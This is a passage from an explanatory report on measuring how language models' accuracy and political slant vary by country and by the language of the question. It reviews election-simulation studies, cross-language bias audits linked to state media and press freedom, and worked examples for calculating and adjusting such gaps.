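Von der Heyde (2025) reported in a talk on the study that the predictions were poor. GPT-4 Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83%, but the actual average was 49%. It named the right winner in 11 of 27 countries, and its predicted party vote shares were off by an average of 7 to 15 points, depending on the country. Its errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. An earlier German study by von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2026) found a similar lean in GPT-3.5 towards the Greens and the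 Left.

The model predicted turnout and party shares better for Western countries with more widely used languages than for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. This is direct evidence of a country gap, because the model, the survey and the English prompt were the same for every country.

But part of the turnout gap arises because GPT-4 Turbo's turnout predictions varied less between countries than actual turnout did, so they were bound to be more accurate where turnout was high. A prediction of 83% would be 6 points too low for Belgium, where 89% voted, and 62 points too high for Croatia, where 21% did. The gap in party shares is harder to dismiss, although newer parties and more changeable voters may make some countries harder for anyone to predict. Subtracting the error of each country's final polls from the model's error would give a better measure of the gap.

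The tests in local languages covered Germany, France, Poland, Sweden and Slovakia.

| Prediction | Result with prompts in the local language, compared with English |
|---|---|
| Turnout | Worse, except in Poland, where it was equally poor in both languages |
| Party shares, Germany and Sweden | Worse |
| Party shares, France and Poland | Slightly better |

English therefore did not always help, even with the same voters and election. Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns across countries, with larger errors on turnout and smaller ones on party shares. Mistral 7B could not do the task and often replied that it was difficult to say. All three models are now old.

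### Chile and the United States

Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro (2025), in *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, compared predictions of individual votes in the United States and Chile. They used 660 respondents from an American survey of the 2020 presidential election and a Chilean survey from late 2022 that covered the run-off of December 2021. Both races had two main candidates, which makes them easier to compare than the German and American elections. The prompts were in English and gave similar details about respondents in both countries, including ideology and party sympathy.

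| Model | Votes predicted correctly, US | Votes predicted correctly, Chile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85% | 62% | 23 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 64% | 23 points |
| Llama 13B | 88% | 69% | 19 points |
| Mistral | 84% | 54% | 30 points |

The average gap is 24 points. If the survey answers matched the official results, always naming the winner would score about 51% in the US and 56% in Chile, so Mistral probably did no better than that in Chile. Training Llama on other Chilean surveys raised its score only from 69% to 71%.

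Memorization of election results does not seem to explain the gap. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, after the American election but before the Chilean one. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended in 2023, after both elections, and it had the same gap of 23 points.

Chilean voters may simply be harder to predict. Few Chileans identify with a party, while an American's party sympathy is nearly enough to predict their vote. Abeliuk and colleagues tried to allow for this with a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees. It predicted 92% of American votes and 90% of Chilean ones, but they tested it on the same people it had learned from, so it could partly memorise their answers. On a question about abortion, it scored 97% for Chileans and 70% for Americans, and it's hard to believe that opinions in one country are really that much more predictable. Testing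 the forest on people it had not seen would show how much of the 24 points reflects the models' knowledge of Chile.

The models predicted vote totals much better than individual votes. Abeliuk and colleagues scored how closely the predicted vote shares matched the real ones, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.84 for the US and 0.86 for Chile, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.93 and 0.92. A model can get a country's result about right while being wrong about many voters, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. The Chilean study therefore supports a gap between the two countries in predicting individual votes, but little or no gap in predicting the national result.

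### Czechia and South Korea

In the Czech test, the best models reproduced the result of the 2021 parliamentary election quite well, with an average error of about 2.5 points per party. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were within the range of the last polls. Dividing the vote equally among the nine options would have given an error of about 8 points. Accuracy was fairly stable across the country's 14 regions. Still, the top two lists finished less than a point apart, so an error of 2.5 points is too large to predict the winner reliably.

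The models' training data also included coverage of the election, since it ran to October 2023 or June 2024, well after the vote. When Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result, its error was 0.5 points, far smaller than that of the simulated voters. Although the prompts contained no election statistics, the models had already learned them in training, so the test can't show how well the method would predict a future Czech election.

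Neruda and colleagues argue that the method is valuable for showing how groups of voters are related. GPT-4o's predicted support for the two main opposition alliances rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.76). Its predicted support for one of them, an alliance of the Pirates and a mayors' party, tended to fall as support for the governing party, ANO, rose (−0.81). These patterns fit a Czech panel survey that followed voters as they switched parties. The match is better evidence of political knowledge than the national total, though the training data probably included articles about who voted for whom too.

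Size also mattered. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, gave 61% of the respondents no chance at all of having voted.

Kang tested Korean prompts on six South Korean elections between 2017 and 2025. The simulation predicted the winner in all three presidential elections, but this is weak evidence, since random guesses between two candidates would be right all three times in one case out of eight. With a basic prompt, 97% of the simulated moderates voted for progressive candidates. Kang added instructions to balance the moderates, which reduced that share to 59% and cut the average error from 36.8 points to 7.1.

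The simulation also greatly underestimated support for a major third candidate, Ahn Cheol-soo, giving him 0.9% of the vote in 2017. Kang raised this to 18.8% by rewriting the description of the race, but he already knew the results. A researcher predicting a future election would not know which wording to trust. A score that counted only the two largest parties would not have shown this error.

Models can also make opposite mistakes about the same election. In South Korea's 2025 election, the Chinese model Qwen3 overestimated the progressive candidate by 11.8 points, while EXAONE, made by the South Korean company LG, leaned 17.2 points towards the conservative one, so the Korean model was further off. Kang found that the simulation also understated regional differences, predicting too few votes for each camp in its strongholds.

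Onami and colleagues replaced party names with anonymous labels to reduce memorisation. But they also gave the simulated voters each party's share at the previous election, so a model could do fairly well by copying those shares. Recording the predictions before the vote, as von der Heyde and colleagues did, is safer.

### Opinion on climate action in 125 countries

Opinion surveys cover many more countries than tests of election predictions do. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* used a 2021–22 Gallup survey that typically covered about 1,000 people per country. Respondents said whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change and estimated how many of their compatriots would. Four models had to predict these estimates.

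| Model | Average error with the country's name only | Average error with full statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 points | 7.0 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 points | 13.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 points | 14.8 points |

The statistics included the country's income, average age and the share of people who said they would give money themselves. Errors with full statistics are averages over test sets of countries. Claude did about as well as ordinary regressions, which had errors of 4.7 to 4.8 points. GPT-4o mini and Gemini did worse with more information because they relied too heavily on the share of people who said they would give.

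The models' errors fell as income per head and internet use rose. Both correlations were strongest for Gemini, at −0.52 for income and −0.49 for internet use. The strongest evidence of a gap therefore comes from the least accurate model, but both correlations were negative for all four models.

It is less clear that missing training text causes this gap. When the researchers swapped the countries' names but kept the statistics, the errors changed by less than a point, so the models were relying mainly on the figures in the prompt. Those figures may predict opinion less accurately in poor countries. Checking whether the regressions also made larger errors there would help test this, because the regressions use no text about any country.

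The study's abstract also reports a correlation of 0.77 between Claude's predictions and the survey, but this is for the difference between how many people would give and how many they thought would give. The prompt included how many would give, so some correlation is likely even if Claude poorly predicted how many people thought would.

### Attitudes in Europe and around the world

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated respondents from 30 countries on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, using small models from Alibaba and Meta. Given only a person's age and gender, the Alibaba model produced no useful ranking of countries, with a typical correlation of −0.03 with the survey. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and adding details such as education and political views did not consistently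 improve it. Predictions for individuals were close to useless in every country.

There was little sign of a gap within Europe. The model was not very accurate in any country, with an average error between 16% and 22% of the answer scale. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries, without a language model, gave an error of about 6%, compared with 18% for the model.

Wang also found an error that could easily be mistaken for ignorance about a country. Most prompts gave the answer scale only as numbers, and the model ranked countries backwards on 10 of the 13 questions where a higher number meant less agreement or less of something. Naming both ends of the scale in words largely corrected the error. Researchers should therefore describe the scale in words before concluding that a model misunderstands opinion in a country such as Bulgaria.

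In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on American attitudes and on values in 63 countries. They compared each model with a lookup table of the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. Sonnet 4.6 matched the table's 58.9% on the American questions. On the worldwide questions, it scored at most 27.7% against the table's 38.8%, and all four models fell 11 to 22 points short.

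This is consistent with a gap, but the questions differed. The worldwide survey had longer answer scales, and its profiles, unlike the American ones, did not include political views or party. Scoring the same questions separately for each of the 63 countries would give a cleaner comparison. Stereotyping, the other main problem, persisted in better models. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers.

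### When the survey itself is weak

All these tests of opinion treat the survey as ground truth, but surveys can be less accurate in poor countries. Interviewers may not reach remote areas, and people who fear the government may hide their views from a stranger. If a survey is 5 points off in Malawi and 2 points off in Germany, a model that predicts true opinion perfectly in both countries will appear to do worse on Malawi.

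Survey questions may also mean different things in different places. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites research warning that the World Values Survey, which Chen and colleagues used, does not measure value orientations comparably outside advanced democracies. The values questions in the European Social Survey are more comparable across countries. Official election results avoid these problems, except where the count is disputed.

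A researcher can estimate a survey's random error by splitting its respondents into two random halves and comparing them. Wang did this and found that the halves ranked the European countries almost identically (a correlation of 0.98). This method doesn't detect a bias that affects both halves, such as leaving out villages. Comparing two independent surveys of the same country is a stronger check.

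Even a small survey may be better than a simulated one. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with the World Values Survey and found that, in more than 86% of cases, a sample of 16 real people was closer to the full survey than the models were. For a country with few polls, a few dozen interviews could be more useful than thousands of simulated ones, and would also give the researcher data for testing the model.

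## Testing whether the answer changes with the language of the question

The language gaps described so far are losses of accuracy, as when chatbots left more out of their Spanish answers about American voting rules than out of their English ones. On contested subjects, a model can also give complete and fluent answers that disagree across languages, such as praising Xi Jinping's record in Chinese and criticising it in English. Researchers look for such slant by comparing the answers.

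### How a paired test works

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how government control of the press affects what models write by asking a model the same political question in English and in another language, such as Chinese. They then translated each reply into the other language with Google Translate, as described on their companion page, *Model Audit*. A second model compared the two replies in the same language and picked the one more favorable to the leader or institution in question. The researchers report the share of comparisons in which it picked the reply to the Chinese question, where 50% means that the language made no difference overall.

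The judge compared each pair twice, once with both replies in English and once with both in Chinese. Translation can soften or sharpen a reply, so the judge saw each one once in its original wording and once in translation. The researchers also randomised the order of the replies, because judges may favour whichever comes first.

The share measures how often one reply is more favourable, but not by how much. If every Chinese reply were slightly more favourable than its English counterpart, the share would be 100%. A scale from very negative to very positive better measures the size of the difference.

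The judge also needs checking, because it could share the leanings of the model it is judging. In the first version of the test, GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus judged Anthropic's. When Waight and colleagues repeated the test on 2026 models, they used a panel of six judges from five developers for most of the models. They also had nine people compare pairs of GPT-3.5 replies without knowing which language each came from. For questions about China, these annotators found the reply to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, their choices were close to chance, so the replies to Chinese-language questions were not simply more positive about everything.

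Replies to the same question also differ when the language stays the same. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) shows how to account for this, although it swaps countries instead of languages. It tested seven open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5, on invented scenarios of war crimes and other violations of international law. For example, Russia attacked Ukraine in one version and Ukraine attacked Russia in the other, with every other detail the same. A judge scored how unevenly each model treated the two countries, from 0 to 15.

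Abboud and colleagues found substantial differences when they reworded only the first sentence and kept the countries the same. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points. A language test needs the same kind of baseline, which a researcher can get by asking each question twice in English and having the judge compare the two replies. In the same study, all seven models were less even-handed with real rivals than with fictional countries or pairs like France and Germany, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. The researchers also hid the countries' names from the judge in some pairs to see whether bias about those countries affected the scores, and the effect was minor.

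### Changes in fact and changes in tone

A reply can be more favourable because it contains different facts or because it describes the same facts more kindly. It may give a lower death toll, for instance, or give the same toll but call the attack a "security operation" instead of an "invasion". To separate the two, the researcher can list the factual statements in each reply, check them against the ground truth, and only then ask judges to rate the tone.

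Omissions should be counted separately, and they aren't proof of slant, because a model may be able to recall a fact in one language but not in another.

Death tolls are a good test of fact because the answer is a number. The researcher could choose 50 airstrikes from the Uppsala data, which give a low, a best and a high estimate for each event, and ask the model how many people each strike killed. Each question should name the date and place, and be asked in both the attackers' language and the language of the people attacked. If language made no difference, the model would give the lower figure in each language about half the time. If it gave the lower figure in the attackers' language for 40 of the 50 strikes, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided less than once in 10,000 tests.

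The researcher should report the median ratio between the two figures, because one wildly wrong estimate could dominate an average. The researcher should also separately count the replies in each language that deny knowing about the strike, since denials of the deadliest strikes could otherwise hide the largest differences.

Questions about territory need careful wording. "Who owns the Spratly Islands?" pushes the model toward an answer that favors one claimant, while "Which countries claim the Spratly Islands?" and "Which countries have troops there?" have answers a researcher can check. Asking all three in Chinese, Vietnamese, Tagalog and English would show whether the language changes the facts in the model's answers or only which claim they favor.

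### Press freedom in 37 countries

Waight and colleagues' largest test covers 37 countries, with about 135 politically sensitive questions for each about its leaders, institutions and the country itself. Their page *Cross-National Audit* compares the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more often the judge found the local-language reply more favourable than the English one. Countries with the freest press showed little difference, and in some of them the local-language reply was slightly less favourable.

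The original results were for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern remained in a repeat that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and the share of more favourable local-language replies. The countries therefore lie close to a straight line, but the correlation does not show how steep the line is. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5 alone.

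The choice of countries limits how widely the result applies. Waight and colleagues included only countries that are home to most of the world's speakers of their main language, so that one government could plausibly shape much of the text in that language. Good Authority puts the threshold at 70%. This rules out Egypt, Mexico and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because Arabic, Spanish and French are each spoken across many countries. The audit therefore can't show what answers a Congolese user would get when asking about Kinshasa's politics in French.

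Estimates for single countries are also rough. With 135 questions, one judgement per question and a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 8 points. Refusals widen it, because the repeat left out any question that a model refused in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, which would leave it about 90 questions per country and a margin of about 10 points. If a model refuses mostly the questions that would embarrass a government, the remaining ones may give a misleading picture.

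The researchers acknowledge that the result is a correlation. Countries without a free press also tend to differ from others in wealth and in how much text exists online in their languages. The English replies are not a neutral baseline either, so if the English-language press is especially critical of authoritarian governments, the gap could come partly from harsher replies in English.

The design also misses a model that favours a government in both languages. *Cross-Model Audit* names DeepSeek V4 Pro as an example and compares models with each other instead, using a Bradley–Terry model. This gives every combination of model and language a strength, and:

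chance that A is judged more favourable than B = a ÷ (a + b)

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B. If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, judges should find A's reply more favourable three times in four. On this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, which the comparison between languages could not show.

### From state media to training data

Waight and colleagues propose that governments influence models without controlling their developers. In their account, a government scripts news, newspapers and websites repeat it, web crawlers collect the copies, and developers train models on them. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary web text. A reader of a state newspaper knows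 who is speaking, but Stewart says "large language models separate the message from the messenger".

The researchers tested this route with Chinese media, starting with the training data. They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, with scripted news and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, matched this material, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. State media therefore supplied a large part of what a model could learn about Chinese politics from this collection.

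Developers rarely publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs that commercial models had learned similar text. They gave each model the first half of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. According to *Memorization Evidence*, they counted a phrase as memorised if the model's ending differed from the real one by less than 40%, measured in character edits. The models in the original study completed 3–10% of the state media phrases, at least as many as of the general phrases. Models from 2026 completed more, but the researchers gave them different instructions and more room to answer. Part of the increase could come from those changes, so it is safer to compare the two kinds of phrase within a single model.

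A model can memorise a phrase without its answers about politics changing. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* therefore also compares the replies of Llama 2 13B with those of a copy trained further on Chinese documents. After only 6,400 scripted news documents, judges found the retrained model's replies more favourable to the government in roughly 80% of comparisons. Unscripted state media had a smaller effect and general Chinese web text a smaller one still. The retrained model was also more favourable in other languages, most of all in those that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

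This experiment is the strongest evidence that state media can cause more favourable replies, because only the training text changed. But Llama 2 is an old model trained on little Chinese text, and it received the documents all together at the end of its training. Commercial models learn from a far larger mixture of text, and their developers then train them further on how to answer. It is still unknown how much of the difference in GPT-5.5's replies comes from state media.

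### Chinese and American issues

A paired test of one country can't show whether a model favours that country or is more positive in one language. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) tested two rival countries, China and the United States. They drew 30 issues on each country from about 13,000 news articles and put each issue into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as for a letter or a report outline. Each request came in three framings and two languages, making 36,000 prompts per model.

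The researchers tested two American models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each reply on a five-point scale from entirely positive to entirely negative about the issue, or marked it as a refusal. The researchers had chosen Gemini from six candidates by comparing each candidate's labels with human ones on 500 replies, where Gemini scored an F1 of 0.81.

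This table shows the percentage of positive replies minus the percentage of negative ones, calculated from their results.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

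Switching the question to Chinese made every model more positive on China issues, by 17 to 43 points. On US issues, the American models also became slightly more positive, so a small part of their shift on China may be a general effect of the language. The Chinese models became more negative on US issues.

The US figures are harder to interpret because some of the US issues aren't really about the United States. These include cooperation between China and Russia against it, and a positive reply about that is hardly pro-American. The China figures come from clearer issues, such as Xi's approach to governing and China's handling of the pandemic.

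The stances in models' replies differed slightly more between languages than between American and Chinese models. Lim and Röttger measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of replies have the same mix of positive, neutral and negative stances and rises as the mixes become less alike. The average was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between the two countries' models.

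Some of the largest differences concerned territory and sovereignty. American policy on Taiwan, Hong Kong and the South China Sea was among the US issues on which DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 differed most between English and Chinese, and their replies in Chinese were more critical of the United States. On Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs, the developer's country made an especially large difference, and models from Chinese developers were more favourable to China or more neutral. The test measured these differences in stance but did not check whether the replies also differed on who controls the territory.

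### World leaders

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked eight models to rate the leaders of 197 countries in English and Mandarin. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each leader's score comes from 39 survey-style questions, such as whether the model approves of the leader's handling of the economy. The researchers averaged the answers, from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 4 (strongly approve), and rescaled them so that −1 is the worst possible score and +1 the best:

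score = (average answer − 2.5) ÷ 1.5

Averaging the eight models' published scores gives this result.

| Leaders of | In English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Authoritarian states | −0.07 | 0.10 |

The models rated both groups higher in Mandarin, authoritarian leaders by 0.17 and democratic leaders by 0.10, so more than half of the authoritarian leaders' gain looks like a general tendency to give higher ratings in Mandarin. The rest of the gain narrowed the gap between the groups, though not in every model. The gap grew slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, and nearly closed for DeepSeek V3 and the small French model Ministral 8B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 refused so often that their scores are less reliable.

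The researchers also asked for a role model of each of 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics. In English, 38% of the names were political figures, and the judge classed 36% of those figures as authoritarian. In Mandarin, the shares were 45% and 42%. Models named people such as Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad, perhaps because they treated "role model" as meaning a famous national figure. When the researchers defined the term as someone worth imitating, the models named fewer authoritarian figures, though still some.

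A model doesn't always favour the country where its developer is based. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rate six leaders and several countries on a five-point scale in March 2025. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three models did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher still and gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings. Mistral, a French model, did not rate Macron higher than the others did.

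Chang and colleagues also gave DeepSeek and GPT-4o the questions in the simplified characters used in mainland China and the traditional ones used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The same sentence can be written in either script, so a difference between the answers points to the text that models learned from in each place. DeepSeek's higher rating of Xi was most marked in simplified characters. Its reasoning, which users can read, also contained notes about avoiding sensitive topics when the question concerned Xi. Rules that a developer adds can therefore push replies in the same direction as the training text, and readers can't tell from the final reply alone which was responsible.

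### Stances that stay the same across languages

Other tests have found little effect of language. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested 15 models on 239 policy statements from European voting advice sites in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They kept only the six models whose answers stayed reasonably stable when the wording changed, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. Overall, the models' stances in the other four languages did not differ significantly from their stances in English. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

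They then trained two of the models on English party manifestos to make them more left-wing or right-wing. The models' opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. This suggests that the same underlying opinions shape the models' answers, whichever language the user chooses.

These findings fit the 37-country audit better than they may seem to. All five languages belong mainly to countries with a relatively free press, where Waight and colleagues also found little difference. The questions also differed, since agreeing that a country should expand welfare is not a judgement on its rulers. The models were mostly small and are now old, so the result needs to be tested again on larger models and in languages such as Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese.

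Whether a model should express the same opinions in every language depends on what the user wants. Weeber and colleagues point out that Europeans' average political views vary considerably from country to country, and the models did not reproduce this variation. This consistency is a failure for someone who wants to simulate Italian voters by writing prompts in Italian, but it is what a good model should provide to someone who wants the same briefing in Rome and London.

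### Foreign propaganda and sanctioned outlets

Chatbots that search the web are fairly good at rejecting specific false stories. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each story, they asked one neutral question about whether the event had happened and one that assumed it had (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, for example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot corrected the premise.

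On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. By a looser measure, the chatbots failed less often than the first page of results from ordinary search engines.

Every question was in English, so the test doesn't show whether a chatbot would do as well in Russian, Arabic or French. The test also used stories that NewsGuard had already checked. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which NPR cites, found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Many local rumours in countries with little press coverage fit that description. But search can help across languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist, told NPR that a chatbot had found the only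 debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and summarised it for him in English.

Chinese models did much worse in a separate NewsGuard audit. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that five of them, including DeepSeek and Qwen, repeated or failed to correct false pro-Chinese claims 60% of the time. The figure is rough because the audit used only ten claims, on subjects such as Taiwan's democracy and the South China Sea disputes.

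A chatbot can reject a false story and still cite the outlets that publish such stories. Analysts at ISD, the institute that audited the Spanish voting answers, asked chatbots about the war in Ukraine through connections in Spain, France, Germany and Italy. Nearly 18% of the 300 answers cited sources that the analysts linked to the Russian state. In July 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported similar findings by other researchers about chatbots such as Gemini.

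Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, tested whether chatbots would get around the European Union's ban on Russian state outlets. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026), it asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other banned outlets. Three gave full summaries with links and quotations, in some cases after opening pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions. The Insider names the three as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

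These findings are consistent with the NPR test. A person who asks for RT's headlines and gets them has received banned material but hasn't necessarily been misled, since the source is clear. The risk is greater when a chatbot uses such an outlet as an ordinary source for a question about the war, though it may be citing the outlet to attribute a claim or rebut it. Search engines are the right baseline, and NPR found that chatbots cited state-linked sites about as often as search engines listed them. It also found that such sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. This suggests that the sources contribute to the failures, though harder questions may simply lead to more citations of these sites.

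A better test would ask each chatbot about the same false stories in several languages and record both its verdict and how it used each source. If answers in Russian cited more state media but debunked just as many stories, the extra citations would matter less.

### Errors and real disputes

Whether a difference between languages is an error depends on what the question asks for.

| Kind of question | Example | If the answers differ by language |
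|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Whom did the electoral commission declare the winner? | At least one answer is wrong |
| Uncertain quantity | How many people did the airstrike kill? | Both may fall within the range of credible estimates, but a consistent tilt towards one side's figures is a bias |
| Disputed status | Who owns the islands? | Each answer is incomplete if it presents one side's claim as settled |
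| Judgement | Is the president doing a good job? | No answer is correct, but users are getting different opinions from the same model |

Some differences between answers in different languages reflect ordinary usage. Japanese speakers call a disputed group of islands the Senkaku and Chinese speakers call them the Diaoyu, and a model that uses the customary name in each language hasn't changed its position. After translation, a judge who sees a different name in each reply can mistake this for bias. Researchers need to tell judges to ignore such names or replace the names with a neutral label before the comparison.

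Consistency isn't enough either, because a model could repeat one government's account in every language and pass a paired test perfectly. Answers to disputed questions should also be checked against a list of required points, as summaries are. A complete answer about the Senkaku Islands would say that Japan administers them and that China and Taiwan claim them. If a model includes all of this in Japanese but leaves out the Chinese claim in English, its English answer has a factual gap that a judge rating tone might miss.

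## Calculating the gap and finding its cause

Suppose a researcher asks one model 250 questions about American politics and 250 matched questions about Turkish politics, each in both English and Turkish. The scores in this example are invented.

| Facts about | Asked in English | Asked in Turkish | Change from English to Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 84% | −6 points |
| Türkiye | 70% | 78% | +8 points |
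| Country gap | 20 points | 6 points | |

In English, the country gap is 90 − 70 = 20 points. Switching to Turkish lowers the score by 6 points on American facts and raises it by 8 on Turkish ones. The difference between those two changes is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of the language depends on the country:

interaction = (78 − 70) − (84 − 90) = 8 + 6 = 14 points

The country gap falls from 20 points to 6, which gives the same figure of 14 points. Averaging the two countries' scores would hide this effect and suggest that language hardly matters, because switching to Turkish changes the average by only 1 point.

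The researcher can also count the facts that the model gets right in only one language. These counts, also invented, are consistent with the scores above.

| Facts about | Right in both | Only in English | Only in Turkish | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Türkiye | 64% | 6% | 14% | 16% |

The 20-point gap in English has two parts. The model gets 16% of the Turkish facts and 7% of the American ones wrong in both languages, which accounts for 9 points. The other 11 points come from facts it gets right only in Turkish, which make up 14% of the Turkish facts and 3% of the American ones. Better recall in English could remove those 11 points without the model learning anything new about Türkiye.

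The same counts give the interaction's margin of error. Switching languages changes whether the answer is right for 12% of the American questions and 20% of the Turkish ones, so:

margin = 1.96 × √[(0.12 − 0.06²) ÷ 250 + (0.20 − 0.08²) ÷ 250] ≈ 0.07

The interaction is therefore 14 points, give or take 7. Detecting a much smaller one would take far more questions.

### Points or proportions

An interaction measured in points can arise because one score starts higher. When Afolabi and colleagues switched from English to Yorùbá, the models lost 22 points on Britain and 9 on Nigeria, an interaction of 13 points. But they kept 56% of their English score on each country (27.5 ÷ 49.2 and 11.2 ÷ 20.1). Switching to Yorùbá may therefore remove the same proportion of whatever a model can answer in English. A proportional loss can't explain the Turkish example, where the language effect is negative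 for one country and positive for the other.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, turned this proportion into a score. They asked each question ten times in its source language, usually English, and ten times in each of the other languages. They then fitted a straight line through zero:

share right in other languages = m × share right in the source language

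The slope m is the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score, and a model that does equally well in every language scores 1. On an exam in 29 languages, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.77 and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 0.58. The larger model still had the larger gap between English and the other languages, at 6.4 points compared with 2.7, because the small model got so little right in English that its scores in other languages could not be much lower.

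### Adjusting for prominence

The 20-point gap in English could also come from the choice of questions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of the American questions concern prominent facts, such as who won the last election, but only 30% of the Turkish ones do.

| Facts about | Score on prominent facts | Score on obscure facts | Share of questions on prominent facts | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
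| United States | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Türkiye | 91% | 61% | 30% | 70% |

The overall scores are weighted averages: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 for the United States and 0.3 × 91 + 0.7 × 61 = 70 for Türkiye. Giving the Turkish questions the American mix produces:

0.8 × 91 + 0.2 × 61 = 85

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. Giving both countries the Turkish mix instead leaves a gap of 7.5 points, because the model's disadvantage on Türkiye is larger for obscure facts (9 points) than for prominent ones (4 points). The 5-point estimate is also uncertain, because only 75 of the 250 Turkish questions concern prominent facts, yet those 75 carry 80% of the weight. Its margin of error is about 6 points, so the adjusted gap could be zero.

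The adjustment is right when the mix differs only because of how the researcher chose the questions. If one person wrote questions about American presidents and another wrote questions about Turkish district mayors, the raw gap mostly reflects their choice of questions. Rewriting the questions would be even better than adjusting.

Adjusting for prominence is wrong when the questions already match by function and the researcher defines prominence by how often the press mentions a fact. The American treasury secretary might then count as prominent and the Turkish finance minister as obscure, though they do the same job and an analyst needs both names. The adjustment would compare the Turkish minister with some little-known American official. Low press coverage is why the minister counts as obscure, so the adjustment would remove the effect that the researcher set out to measure.

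The 5-point figure still measures a narrower gap, the one that remains when the Turkish facts are as widely reported as the American ones. A study can report both numbers if it explains what each one means. For the main comparison, prominence should refer to a fact's standing within its own country, such as whether an office is national or provincial.

Obscurity is also worth examining, not just adjusting for, because models struggle to recall obscure facts even when they have stored them. Reasoning in writing before answering helps models recall these facts. Calderon and colleagues found that it cut Gemini 3 Pro's gap in recall between popular and rare facts from 21 points to about 12.

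### Five possible causes

Once the gap is measured, the next step is to find out why it exists. Each cause calls for a different test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
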